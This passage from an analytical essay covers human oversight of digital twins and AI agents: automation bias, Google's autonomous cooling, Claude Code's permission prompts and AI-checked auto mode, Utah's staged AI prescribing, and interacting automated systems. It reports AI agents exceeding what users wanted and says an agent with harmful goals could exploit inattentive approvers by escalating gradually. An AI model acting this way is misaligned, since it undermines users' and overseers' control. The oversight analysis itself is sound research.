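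How often people catch an AI's errors also depends on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Participants caught 82 per cent of errors such as confused digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required understanding the rules for what counted as an emission. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. Similarly, an operator may quickly spot an impossible steel level but never notice that the model measures the wrong thing.

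Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct value themselves. They present this as a sign of mental shortcuts, but overall accuracy was slightly higher with this requirement (68 per cent against 66) because participants also rejected fewer correct figures. Making corrections slightly more work can therefore discourage bad corrections as well as good ones.

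Other results suggest that the tendency varies between groups. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task and compared them with members of the public of similar age and education. Participants made their own identification first, then saw advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched the quality of its advice more closely than the public's trust did. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it. People can also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, and reject correct advice from an algorithm, which can be deadly too. When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew had overruled a combat system that had identified the aircraft correctly, according to Kahn and colleagues.

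The experiment may understate how far people would rely on a live twin, because its participants committed to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas the operator of a live twin usually sees the model's estimate first. It also matters whether the task resembles people's real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. The four that found none all had experts doing tasks from their own work, while several of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. That can't be the whole explanation, since Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were experts reading mammograms and still showed the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are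 for the result.

Designers can at least change the interface. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases, three of them with planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three different language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher. The traffic light gave the kind of warning that Buijsman and colleagues find missing, and a twin could give a similar one by marking its least certain readings.

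These experiments lasted hours at most, and none tested the operators of an industrial twin. Someone who works with the same model for years might learn its weak spots or stop looking for them. The experiments do show that a person who makes the final decision can still accept the machine's mistake, even after training, and that how often this happens depends partly on how they receive the advice.

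### A model that has changed since its test

The company behind the diagnostic assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested made no functional changes, content updates or bug fixes during the study, so the results apply to one version of the product. An adaptive twin's parameters keep changing as it learns. If engineers approve it in January, operators will be consulting a model with different parameters by June.

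Usually this is an improvement, because the caster has changed too. But learning can hide a fault. Suppose the level sensor starts to read too low, and the error grows by 0.1 millimetres a second. The plant's PID controller, which is separate from the twin, responds to the apparent fall by slowing the withdrawal until the reading holds steady. The real level then rises by 0.1 millimetres a second.

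A static model with the correct inflow would predict that rise from the slower withdrawal. After ten minutes, its forecast would be 60 millimetres above the sensor reading, and the gap would alert the operator. The adaptive model instead calculates a new inflow from the faulty reading. If the steel normally moves at 50 millimetres a second, lowering the estimated inflow by 0.2 per cent makes the forecast match the reading. The mould keeps filling, but the operator sees a model that fits the data almost perfectly.

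The static model outperforms the learning one here only because the example gives it an exact inflow. If the real inflow varied by even one per cent, the static model would raise false alarms constantly, which is a good reason to use one that learns. Freezing the learning model's parameters would keep the original test valid, but the model would become less accurate as the nozzle wore. The engineers could instead limit how far each parameter may move before someone investigates, but a limit loose enough for normal variation would miss a change of 0.2 per cent. A second, independent level sensor would reveal the fault more directly.

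A long run of good performance makes such a fault harder to catch. Lyell and Coiera, whom Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people make significantly more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If an adaptive twin improves for months, people may therefore be checking it least closely when an unnoticed sensor fault starts to corrupt it.

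Burr and colleagues list loosening the coupling as an easily reversible change, and a plant can disconnect a data feed in minutes. Undoing the learning takes more preparation. The engineers need a saved copy of the parameters they tested, and they need to know when the learning went wrong, or they may restore a version that already contains the error. Even a sound copy reflects the caster as it was when they saved it, so they would have to test the copy again before anyone relied on it.

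## Second step: from giving advice to taking action

At the steel caster, the live twin gave advice every 30 seconds, but the operator needed two minutes to judge each recommendation. One way to close that gap is to let the twin change the set point itself. The plant then moves from Adaptive Monitor to Active Steering (⟨E, T, A⟩ → ⟨I, T, A⟩), even though the sensors, the model and how it learns can all stay the same.

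The main difference is what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator takes a ten-minute phone call, the caster stays at its old setting under an Adaptive Monitor, but under Active Steering the software could make 20 changes, and the operator's job is to stop the bad ones. The twin also starts to learn from the effects of its own commands. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, consider this a strength of systems that act, since every action tests an expectation and can reveal a mistake, though at a caster those tests use real steel.

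An organisation can also stop halfway, letting the software propose actions but carry them out only after a person approves. The cases below show people giving up manual work at Google, and giving up approval of actions in a coding tool and a prescribing service. Only Google's system controls a physical plant through a model continually updated with live data. The other two are not digital twins, so they are evidence only about the agency scale.

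### Data-centre cooling at Google

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended ways to cool data centres with less energy. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. Two years later, software was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, according to Gamble and Gao's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

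The operators themselves had prompted the change. They had learned from the recommendations, for instance to spread the cooling load across more equipment instead of less, but found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision. They asked whether Google could get similar savings without the manual work. The people in charge therefore gave up the decisions willingly and were glad to hand over a tedious part of their job.

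The new system repeated the same loop every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collected a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded actions in which it had low confidence, then chose those that would use the least energy within safety limits that the operators had defined.
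4. The data centre's local control system checked the commands against its own limits and carried them out.

That makes 288 rounds a day. A person who spent two minutes vetting each one would need almost ten hours.

The system used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than the historical baseline at launch, and around 30 per cent less nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger saving to training data, which grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million examples over about the same period. Other causes, such as engineers' adjustments, could have contributed. Gamble and Gao give no separate figure for the advisory system, so it is unclear how much of the saving came from better advice and how much from letting software act on it.

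Google limited the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which would return the plant to the site's existing rules and heuristics. If the AI broke a safety constraint, the plant would automatically switch to a neutral state. People could therefore still set limits, intervene and return to the earlier controls, although they no longer chose each action. They sometimes understood the AI's actions only afterwards. Dan Fuenffinger, one of the operators, said he was amazed when the AI learned to exploit winter weather to produce colder water than normal.

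Gamble and Gao expected to widen the operating range as the technology matured. That could save more energy, but it could also take the plant further from the conditions people wrote the backup rules for. The exit is useful only while someone keeps those rules up to date.

Google's account is now dated, and it covers only the first months of one company's system. San and colleagues' findings on industrial twins suggest that autonomous control of physical equipment was still mostly narrow in 2026. Zhu and Cai reviewed evidence up to the end of August 2026 and conclude that robots and self-driving laboratories can work within set limits, but that nobody has yet shown they can run reliably unattended in open settings.

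Access to equipment may spread faster than that evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, previewed a Model Hardware Standard, a shared software layer through which AI agents could find and operate many kinds of programmable device. Google's engineers built their controls around one task, but a general-purpose agent could gain access to a cooling plant through such a layer even if no one had done comparable work on the hazards of cooling.

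### Claude Code and the unread prompt

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before doing either. Users could switch these requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

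The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (stretches of work before the agent stops), compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who disliked the tool may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session. Users also interrupted for different reasons. The largest group of interruptions, 32 per cent, supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Someone who notices that an agent has stalled is paying attention, but might still miss a dangerous command.

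Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). People evidently use their judgement about what the agent should set out to do, but they seldom refuse the individual commands that follow.

A high approval rate doesn't show whether users are reading the requests. Suppose users never refuse a safe command. If 3 per cent of commands are bad and users refuse them all, the approval rate is 97 per cent. If 22 per cent are bad and users refuse only one in seven of those, the approval rate is still about 97 per cent. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which commands are bad.

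Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for, and approving the request never ran anything harmful. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic check. The table shows the published counts and the remaining figures, which were calculated by subtraction.

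| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and the automatic check caught 89 per cent. Blocking everything that either flagged would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automatic check stopped alone.

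The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. At that rate, users approve 19 out of 20 dangerous commands, so asking for approval does little more than notify them of what is about to happen.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans. Routine actions go ahead without asking the user. If the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user.

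Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the check is another AI model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a bad command. Users can change the rules about what to block, so they still make some decisions about kinds of action, but they don't decide on each action as it comes up.

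In this test, detection of dangerous commands was much better when people made fewer decisions. This counts against equating control with the number of decisions people make. A developer whose agent can't easily delete a database has more control over the outcome than one who approves the deletion without reading it.

However, the result comes from the company that sells the product, the testers were not risking their own code, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's engineers had earlier tried the check on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses they examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

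The engineers wrote that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. They did not recommend it as a replacement for such review on high-stakes infrastructure. The agent and the model that checks it are both Claude models, so they may share weaknesses that a careful person would not have.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

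### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Claude Code's users drifted towards giving the agent more freedom before Anthropic changed the default. In Utah, regulators and a company set out the steps beforehand. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues first-time acne prescriptions, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Physicians oversee it in three stages:

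| Patients | What the physician does | What the physician can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | The patient receiving a wrong treatment |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | Continued use of a wrong treatment |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Continued use, if the sample includes the case |

The last column is an inference from the order of events. It shows that the largest change in authority comes after the hundredth patient. Until then, the AI gives advice and a doctor decides. Afterwards, a patient may already have started the treatment by the time a doctor first disagrees with it.

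Utah limits the possible damage by limiting the task. Nolla may treat only mild acne, and only with topical medications from an approved list, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office says it becomes less willing to test a use as the harm from a wrong answer grows and becomes harder to undo. It also says its clinical pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule". A tool typically must agree with the clinicians who check it at a set rate, and it stops advancing if it misses a benchmark.

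The pilot is also easy to end. The *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), made by that Utah office and its partners, gives Nolla permission for 12 months and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. The office can end such an agreement at any time and for any reason, and the ordinary rules then apply again.

A perfect record over 100 patients is limited evidence of safety. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 independent cases is (1 − e)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when e is about 3 per cent. The record is therefore still compatible with an error rate of nearly 3 per cent. After 500 perfect cases, this upper limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. Both limits assume that the doctors notice every error, and they double if the doctors notice only half.

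A doctor who checks a weekly sample will take longer to notice a problem. Suppose the AI writes 200 prescriptions a week, two of them wrong, and the doctor checks 20 at random. The chance of finding a wrong one is about 19 per cent a week, so finding the first would take about five weeks on average. By then, around ten patients would have had a wrong prescription. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for a heart drug.

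An earlier Utah pilot shows how contentious the later stages can be. In it, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10 per cent, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the pilot immediately. It objected that the state had gone ahead without consulting the board and had possibly put patients at risk. The state refused because, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a physician was still reviewing every renewal and the programme therefore already met the standard of care. That was a good reason not to stop the pilot in April, but it can't justify the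 later phases, in which the AI would act before a doctor reviewed its decision. For those, the state relied on its requirement that the AI show consistent safety before each new phase.

The limited early results were reassuring. Hooper Lundy, a law firm, reports that the recorded incidents posed at most minor-to-moderate risk. Regulators have also tightened one condition. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each medication group. The medical board has since set up an AI working group that meets regularly with the policy office.

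### Five roles for the user

The five user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* divide the work between person and agent differently. The steel-caster examples here are illustrations.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided | At the caster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The supervisor asks for a forecast and sets the speed |
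| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over any of them | The agent schedules nozzle changes while the supervisor manages the level |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads but asks for expertise and preferences | The agent plans the shift and asks whether quality or output matters more |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action | The agent runs the line and asks before any large change to the set point |
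| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can read the logs or shut it down | The supervisor has a screen and an emergency stop |

The framework treats the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. A plant can therefore keep an Adaptive Monitor even when its model has become good enough to act alone.

The three deployments fit the scale only roughly. Google's staff were operators in 2016. By 2018 they were between approvers and observers, because the AI acted without waiting for their consent but they could still set its limits and override single actions. In auto mode, Claude Code's users are approvers, but another model does most of the approving and the agent seldom needs to ask them. A Utah doctor who reviews a prescription afterwards has more power than an observer, because the doctor can stop the treatment, but less than an approver, who could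 prevent it from starting.

The roles describe what users are allowed to do, not how much attention they pay. A doctor who examines each case and a developer who clicks through 50 requests are both approvers. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists such rubber-stamping as an open problem. It also suggests that an agent with harmful goals could exploit inattentive users by gradually getting them to approve riskier actions.

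### Does staged autonomy wear oversight away?

Google's limits and Utah's patient thresholds are examples of staged autonomy, in which a system gains authority as it proves reliable. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) recommend this approach in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*. In their framework, agents begin as assistants, then collaborate with people, then carry out limited tasks under supervision, and finally act more freely within rules that people can audit. Logs, escalation rules and the ability to return to an earlier arrangement stay in place throughout.

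There is a good engineering case for this. Nobody can learn everything about a system before it is in use, and mistakes do less damage while its authority is small. Expanding that authority in stages can also save human attention for the decisions that need it. Anthropic argues on similar grounds against laws requiring approval of every action, which it expects to create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, but its later experiment supports the point. Cheng and colleagues offer less evidence, since their email agent example is an illustration, not a test.

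The objection is that the people who judge whether a system is ready may be losing the habit of checking it. Suppose a doctor agrees with 98 per cent of an AI's prescriptions. The AI may be excellent, or the doctor may be showing automation bias. Either way, the agreement rate counts towards moving the system to the next stage. A good record then leads people to check less, so they find fewer of the errors that would spoil it. A system may also move only forward through the stages if, as in the safety frameworks that Carlucci and colleagues examined, nobody is named as having the authority to scale it back.

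Both views predict that people will step in less often as a system gains authority. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which suggests that people stepped in less because the agent needed less help, although Claude itself classified which tasks had succeeded. The fall in interventions alone could equally have meant that staff had stopped monitoring the agent.

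Approving every action is the weakest form of oversight in this evidence, and replacing it need not reduce control. Zhu and Cai propose a stricter condition for expanding an agent's authority, which they call justified delegation. It requires evidence that the agent's authority has clear bounds, that people can trace its actions and detect its failures, and that they can recover safely. An agent can meet a target for agreement with its reviewers without meeting any of these conditions. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

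### Planted errors and blind decisions

The most direct way to settle the question is to plant errors and see who catches them. Anthropic did this once with each person, in a single session. Repeating it over months, with developers working on their own projects, would show whether experienced users still watch for danger after they stop approving each command. If staged autonomy is working, people should keep catching serious errors, or an automatic check should catch them instead. If it is weakening oversight, more of these errors will go uncaught, even while approval rates look excellent.

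Utah could test its physicians in the same way by adding fictional patients to the review queue, some with a wrong prescription. No real patient would be at risk. The most important comparison would be between the share of errors physicians catch in the first 100 patients and the share they catch in the weekly samples, after they have seen hundreds of correct decisions.

Doctors could also choose a treatment for a random set of patients before seeing the AI's choice. Suppose they agree with the AI 85 per cent of the time when they decide first, and 97 per cent when they see its answer first. The extra 12 percentage points would reflect the answer's influence on the doctors, so they should not count as evidence that the AI is accurate. The 85 per cent would need to be compared with how often two doctors agree when they decide independently, because they also disagree on some cases.

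*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes a test to measure the least human help an agent needs. Evaluators first run the agent with no help, then add human involvement step by step until it reaches a set success rate. If the agent needs careful review to reach that rate, and its reviewers have started missing planted errors, it has more authority than the evidence supports.

Interruptions also need a better measure than their frequency. A rise from 5 to 9 per cent of turns would be reassuring if the extra interruptions came just before harmful actions, but much less so if most came when the agent was slow. Unannounced drills, in which operators run the cooling without the AI for a day, could test Google's exit to rule-based control. Regulators could also publish how often a system has lost authority after a poor result and how often it has gained authority.

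## Third step: many systems acting on one another

A city or a power grid can move from Active Steering to Symbiotic (⟨I, T, A⟩ → ⟨D, T, A⟩) without anyone deciding it should. A second system is enough to cause this if its actions change the conditions in which the first one works. Each owner still controls their own system, but the overall result now depends on how the systems respond to one another, which no single owner controls.

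### Ten thousand chargers at the cheapest hour

Suppose the owners of 10,000 electric cars plug them in overnight. Each car needs two hours at 7 kilowatts, and software in each charger looks for the cheapest time to start. If electricity is cheapest from 2 a.m., every charger starts then, and together they draw

10,000 × 7 kW = 70 MW

The cars need 140 megawatt-hours in total. Spread over eight hours, the charging would average 17.5 megawatts. A local network with 40 megawatts to spare could easily handle that, but the first pattern would overload it.

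Every owner has full control of their own charger. But an owner who unplugs their car to reduce the peak lowers it by only 7 kW, or one ten-thousandth of the peak, and then has to charge at a more expensive time. An engineer who inspected the chargers one by one would find them all working correctly.

The peak occurs because the chargers all respond in the same way. If each picked one of four two-hour slots at random, about 2,500 would run at a time. Demand would average 17.5 MW and rarely differ from that by more than 1 MW. This would not require a central controller, but most owners would save less.

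### Does it happen with real prices?

Burr and colleagues say that a 2019 study demonstrated this effect in cars that respond to prices. The team's published work gives this claim only limited support. In *Investigating Emergent Behavior caused by Electric Vehicles in the Smart Grid*, Gross, Binder and colleagues (2019) say they expect the peaks, and attribute them to social habits that lead people to charge at the same time.

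A companion paper by Binder, Fischinger and colleagues (2019), *Enabling architecture based Co-Simulation of complex Smart Grid applications*, describes a price-responsive version. It simulated 50 households, 30 electric cars and 30 solar installations for 24 hours. Every three minutes, each car's software checked the battery and the price, and charged the car only if the price was at or below a set limit. One example car charged at night, before noon and in the afternoon, at up to 2,000 watts. The paper reports no synchronised peak, but the simulation was designed to test a link between two pieces of engineering software, so it provides little evidence for or against the risk.

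*Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of price-responsive charging and found that almost all reported a new peak. However, 34 of the 38 simulations among them kept the electricity price fixed no matter how many cars responded to it. In a real market, millions of cars charging in the cheapest hour would push up the price in that hour, and some would then do better to charge at another time.

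Hirth simulated 100 households on a local German grid both ways, using data for 2025:

| | Fixed prices | Prices that respond to charging |
|---|---|---|
| Change in peak demand when half the households have a price-optimised car | +260% | +5% |
| Share of households with such a car at which the peak passes its old level | 5–10% | About 35% |
| Highest charging power of the whole fleet | Full rated power | About half of rated power |

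These peaks are adjusted for the extra electricity that the cars use. Without the adjustment, the 5 per cent becomes about a quarter.

The cars and their aim of minimising the bill are the same in both columns. Only the link between their charging and the price differs, so one could not tell which result to expect by inspecting a single car. Interaction can be helpful, since here it spreads the charging out.

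The reassuring result depends on electricity retailers correctly predicting how their customers' cars will respond, and Hirth cites anecdotal evidence that retailers don't yet do this. It also assumes the cars are spread evenly across the country. If only a quarter of local grids have this many cars, the peaks on those grids rise by about three quarters, because cars concentrated in a few neighbourhoods have less effect on the national price. Five of the six studies that used field or meter data also found new peaks, even though electric cars were still fairly rare.

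### A jam with no obstruction

Burr and colleagues describe a similar problem on the road. One manufacturer's digital twin detects congestion ahead and instructs its cars to change lanes. A second manufacturer's twin classifies the wave of lane changes as an obstruction and starts collision avoidance. The public transport twin detects the unusual movements and slows its vehicles. Traffic jams even though nothing is blocking the road and each response was reasonable on its own.

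All three twins in this thought experiment follow fixed rules, so it belongs to the Swarm configuration, ⟨D, T, S⟩, which is not on the six-stage path. It shows that static parts can behave unpredictably together, so a ban on learning would not remove the main risk of this step. Burr and colleagues still see fixed rules as a possible safeguard, because people can audit each part.

Learning makes the combination harder to test, because a joint simulation of three fleets can go out of date when any one of them learns. The number of combinations also grows quickly, from three pairs with three fleets to 190 pairs with 20, not counting larger groups.

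### Accurate forecasts and bad outcomes

Burr and colleagues cite *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) for the mathematical claim that when several twins with different objectives shape the same traffic, the equilibrium can be arbitrarily far from the social optimum. An equilibrium here is a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own action. The cited paper does contain a similar result, but its model has only one central forecaster and many people whose outcomes depend on one another.

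In the model, people decide whether to help prevent a disaster. Helping costs a share c of a person's wealth. If at least a fraction T of the group helps, everyone is safe. Otherwise, each person loses everything with probability r. In the best case, just enough people help and the average person keeps a share 1 − cT. But it is also an equilibrium for nobody to help, because one person can't prevent the disaster alone. The average person then keeps 1 − r. The ratio between the two is called the price of anarchy:

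(1 − cT) / (1 − r)

If helping costs a fifth of a person's wealth and half the group must help, the ratio is 1.5 when r is 0.4 and 90 when r is 0.99. It grows without limit as the disaster becomes certain. However, the formula applies to people acting without a forecaster and does not cover competing twins.

More surprisingly, the paper shows that a forecast can become perfectly accurate while leaving a group as badly off as it can be. Suppose 50 people out of 100 must help, and everyone believes a public forecast of how many will. Helping is worthwhile only for someone who expects exactly 49 others to do it. If the forecast is 70, everyone thinks the group will manage without them, and if it is 30, everyone thinks the effort is hopeless. Nobody helps in either case, so the forecaster retrains on that result and predicts zero, which is correct from then on.

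Only one of the 101 possible first forecasts, exactly 50 helpers out of 100, avoids this collapse. Góis and colleagues prove that the collapse becomes almost certain as the group grows. They also simulated networks of 20 people who trusted the forecaster less after it made mistakes. Training the forecaster for accuracy again led to very little cooperation, unless the threshold was low. Training it for welfare produced more cooperation but less accurate forecasts. The model leaves out that real people may help out of habit or duty, so the result is a warning about using accuracy as the only goal.

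Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, do study several forecasters who influence the same outcome. In their model the equilibrium is also the best result, so the difficulty lies in reaching it. A simplified example shows why. Several navigation companies forecast the delay on a road. Drivers avoid the road when the forecast is high, which shortens the delay. After each round, every company corrects its forecast by a tenth of its error. If the companies start with the same forecast and L is their combined influence on the delay, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by

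1 − 0.1 × (1 + L)

When L is 15, the result is −0.6. The forecasts alternate between too high and too low, but the distance shrinks by 40 per cent each round. When L is 25, the result is −1.6, and the distance grows by 60 per cent each round. The companies are just as cautious as before, but their forecasts now affect the road more.

Piliouras and Yu prove that a more complicated learning rule also leads to the equilibrium if learning is slow enough. They also prove that, at any fixed speed of learning, enough combined influence can produce chaos, in which tiny differences at the start grow until nobody can predict the system's course. A single forecaster with enough influence can cause chaos too. Splitting one dominant navigation company into ten would therefore not help if all ten used the same method and drivers followed their directions as closely as before.

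### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets provide a documented case of many systems acting on one another, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (2010) reconstructed in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The trading programs involved acted on shared conditions faster than people could follow, though they were not digital twins.

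That afternoon, with traders already nervous, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size by the same investor had taken more than five hours.

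High-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts, then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together added only about 200 to their holdings. This raised the trading volume without bringing in many buyers who would hold the contracts, and the higher volume made the selling program sell faster. The contract lost more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, after which the price stabilised and began to recover.

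The selling rule was fixed and simple, and might have done little harm in a calmer market. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty in the United States to placing orders he never meant to carry out, and prosecutors said those orders contributed to the crash. The crash is still good evidence that programs can amplify one another's effects, but his conduct makes it less clear evidence that harm can arise when every part of a system behaves properly.

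The pause shows that the exchange still had control. It could stop the fall because every order for that contract passed through it, whereas no trader could have done so alone. A grid operator or a road authority may have similar power over the conditions that separate systems share. Any such body also needs to be able to act in time, which for the exchange meant using an automatic rule.

### AI agents that form a habit

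In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) directly tested interaction between AI agents based on large language models, in groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two agents each chose a name from a list and received a reward if the names matched or a penalty if they didn't. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, and nobody told them they belonged to a larger group.

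The groups nevertheless settled on shared names. They also favoured some names over others, even when agents tested alone showed no preference, so testing each agent separately would have missed this bias. A small minority of agents that always used a different name could sometimes switch the whole group to it.

The agents' agreement is unsurprising because the game rewarded it, and they controlled nothing outside the game. The group bias matters more here because companies often test an AI agent alone before deploying many copies of it.

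Copies of one model may also make the same mistakes. Zhu and Cai list correlated failure among the drawbacks of systems with several agents. Suppose three AI agents check every command and each misses 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss one dangerous command in a thousand. If their errors are identical, all three miss one in ten, and the second and third checks add nothing.

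### Is agency itself distributed?

Burr and colleagues go further than saying that systems interact. They write that at this stage agency is spread across the parts and their relationships, so that nobody can divide it among separate components. That could mean any of three things:

- **Unintended effects.** The parts make the decisions, and together they produce a result that nobody chose.
- **Untraceable decisions.** Nobody can work out which decision caused the result.
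- **A new agent.** The parts together form something that has aims and acts on them.

Strong evidence for unintended effects comes from the flash crash, the field studies of charging and the bias in groups of AI agents. None of these effects requires any agency beyond that of the individual systems and the people who run them.

Whether decisions are untraceable depends on the case. With the 10,000 chargers, a complete record would show exactly what each one did and why, but no single decision in it would account for the outcome. After the flash crash, regulators could reconstruct trades second by second, but it took them nearly five months, and Sarao's part became public only years later. If the systems learn, investigators would also need to know each model's parameters at the time, and rival companies may hold those records. Decisions are therefore often slow and expensive to trace, but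 that doesn't make them untraceable.

The evidence that interacting systems form a new agent is weak. An agent normally finds another way to pursue its aim when something blocks it, as a company can by finding a new supplier. The futures market did not resume its fall after the five-second pause. Hirth's simulated market does correct disturbances, since cars move into an hour when it becomes cheap. But a PID controller also corrects disturbances, and it doesn't meet Burr and colleagues' definition of "agentic".

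A group of systems could still count as one agent. Zhu and Cai treat even a single AI agent as a combination of a model, the software around it, its environment and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. By that standard, it makes sense to call a team of AI agents one agent if a company gives them a common objective and lets them divide up the work. Competing car manufacturers' fleets would not meet the standard, because they have separate objectives and nobody has delegated a joint task to them. Burr and colleagues allow for part of this in a footnote, which says that people can be clearly identified as a source of agency even when they depend on a coupled system to exercise it.

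### Who is responsible

Burr and colleagues ask who would be liable if a traffic pattern produced by several twins caused an accident, even though each twin had followed certified rules. Following the rules does not fully settle liability for an unintended effect. A manufacturer that knows its cars will share the road with other automated fleets can foresee that the fleets will interact, and can reasonably be expected to test for this. The authority that certifies each fleet separately also bears some responsibility if it never examines them together.

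Some duties can belong only to whoever controls the conditions that the systems share. No car owner can prevent a charging peak, but a grid operator can monitor for one, and a tariff designer can avoid giving every car the same reason to start charging at once. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (2022) suggests that governments could play a similar role by limiting how far competing platforms manipulate users' preferences to make them easier to predict.

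Where decisions are hard to trace, the priority is to keep compatible records and to agree in advance who pays if an investigation can't determine the cause. US regulators took the first of these measures after the flash crash, when in 2012 they required exchanges to build a consolidated audit trail that tracks orders across markets.

Blaming the whole network as if it were a new agent would mostly protect the companies and authorities that could have prevented the harm, because a traffic pattern cannot pay compensation or answer questions in court. A company can be held responsible as a group because it has assets, officers and procedures for making decisions, which rival fleets do not share.

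Zhu and Cai also distinguish people who delegate authority to a system from those who are only affected by it. A cyclist hit during an automated jam may never have used any of the systems involved or agreed to their terms. Zhu and Cai argue that such people need their own ways to receive notice, object and obtain a remedy. With several companies involved, the cyclist would need somewhere to bring a claim before anyone had worked out which system was at fault.

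## Fourth step: when the model shapes what it measures

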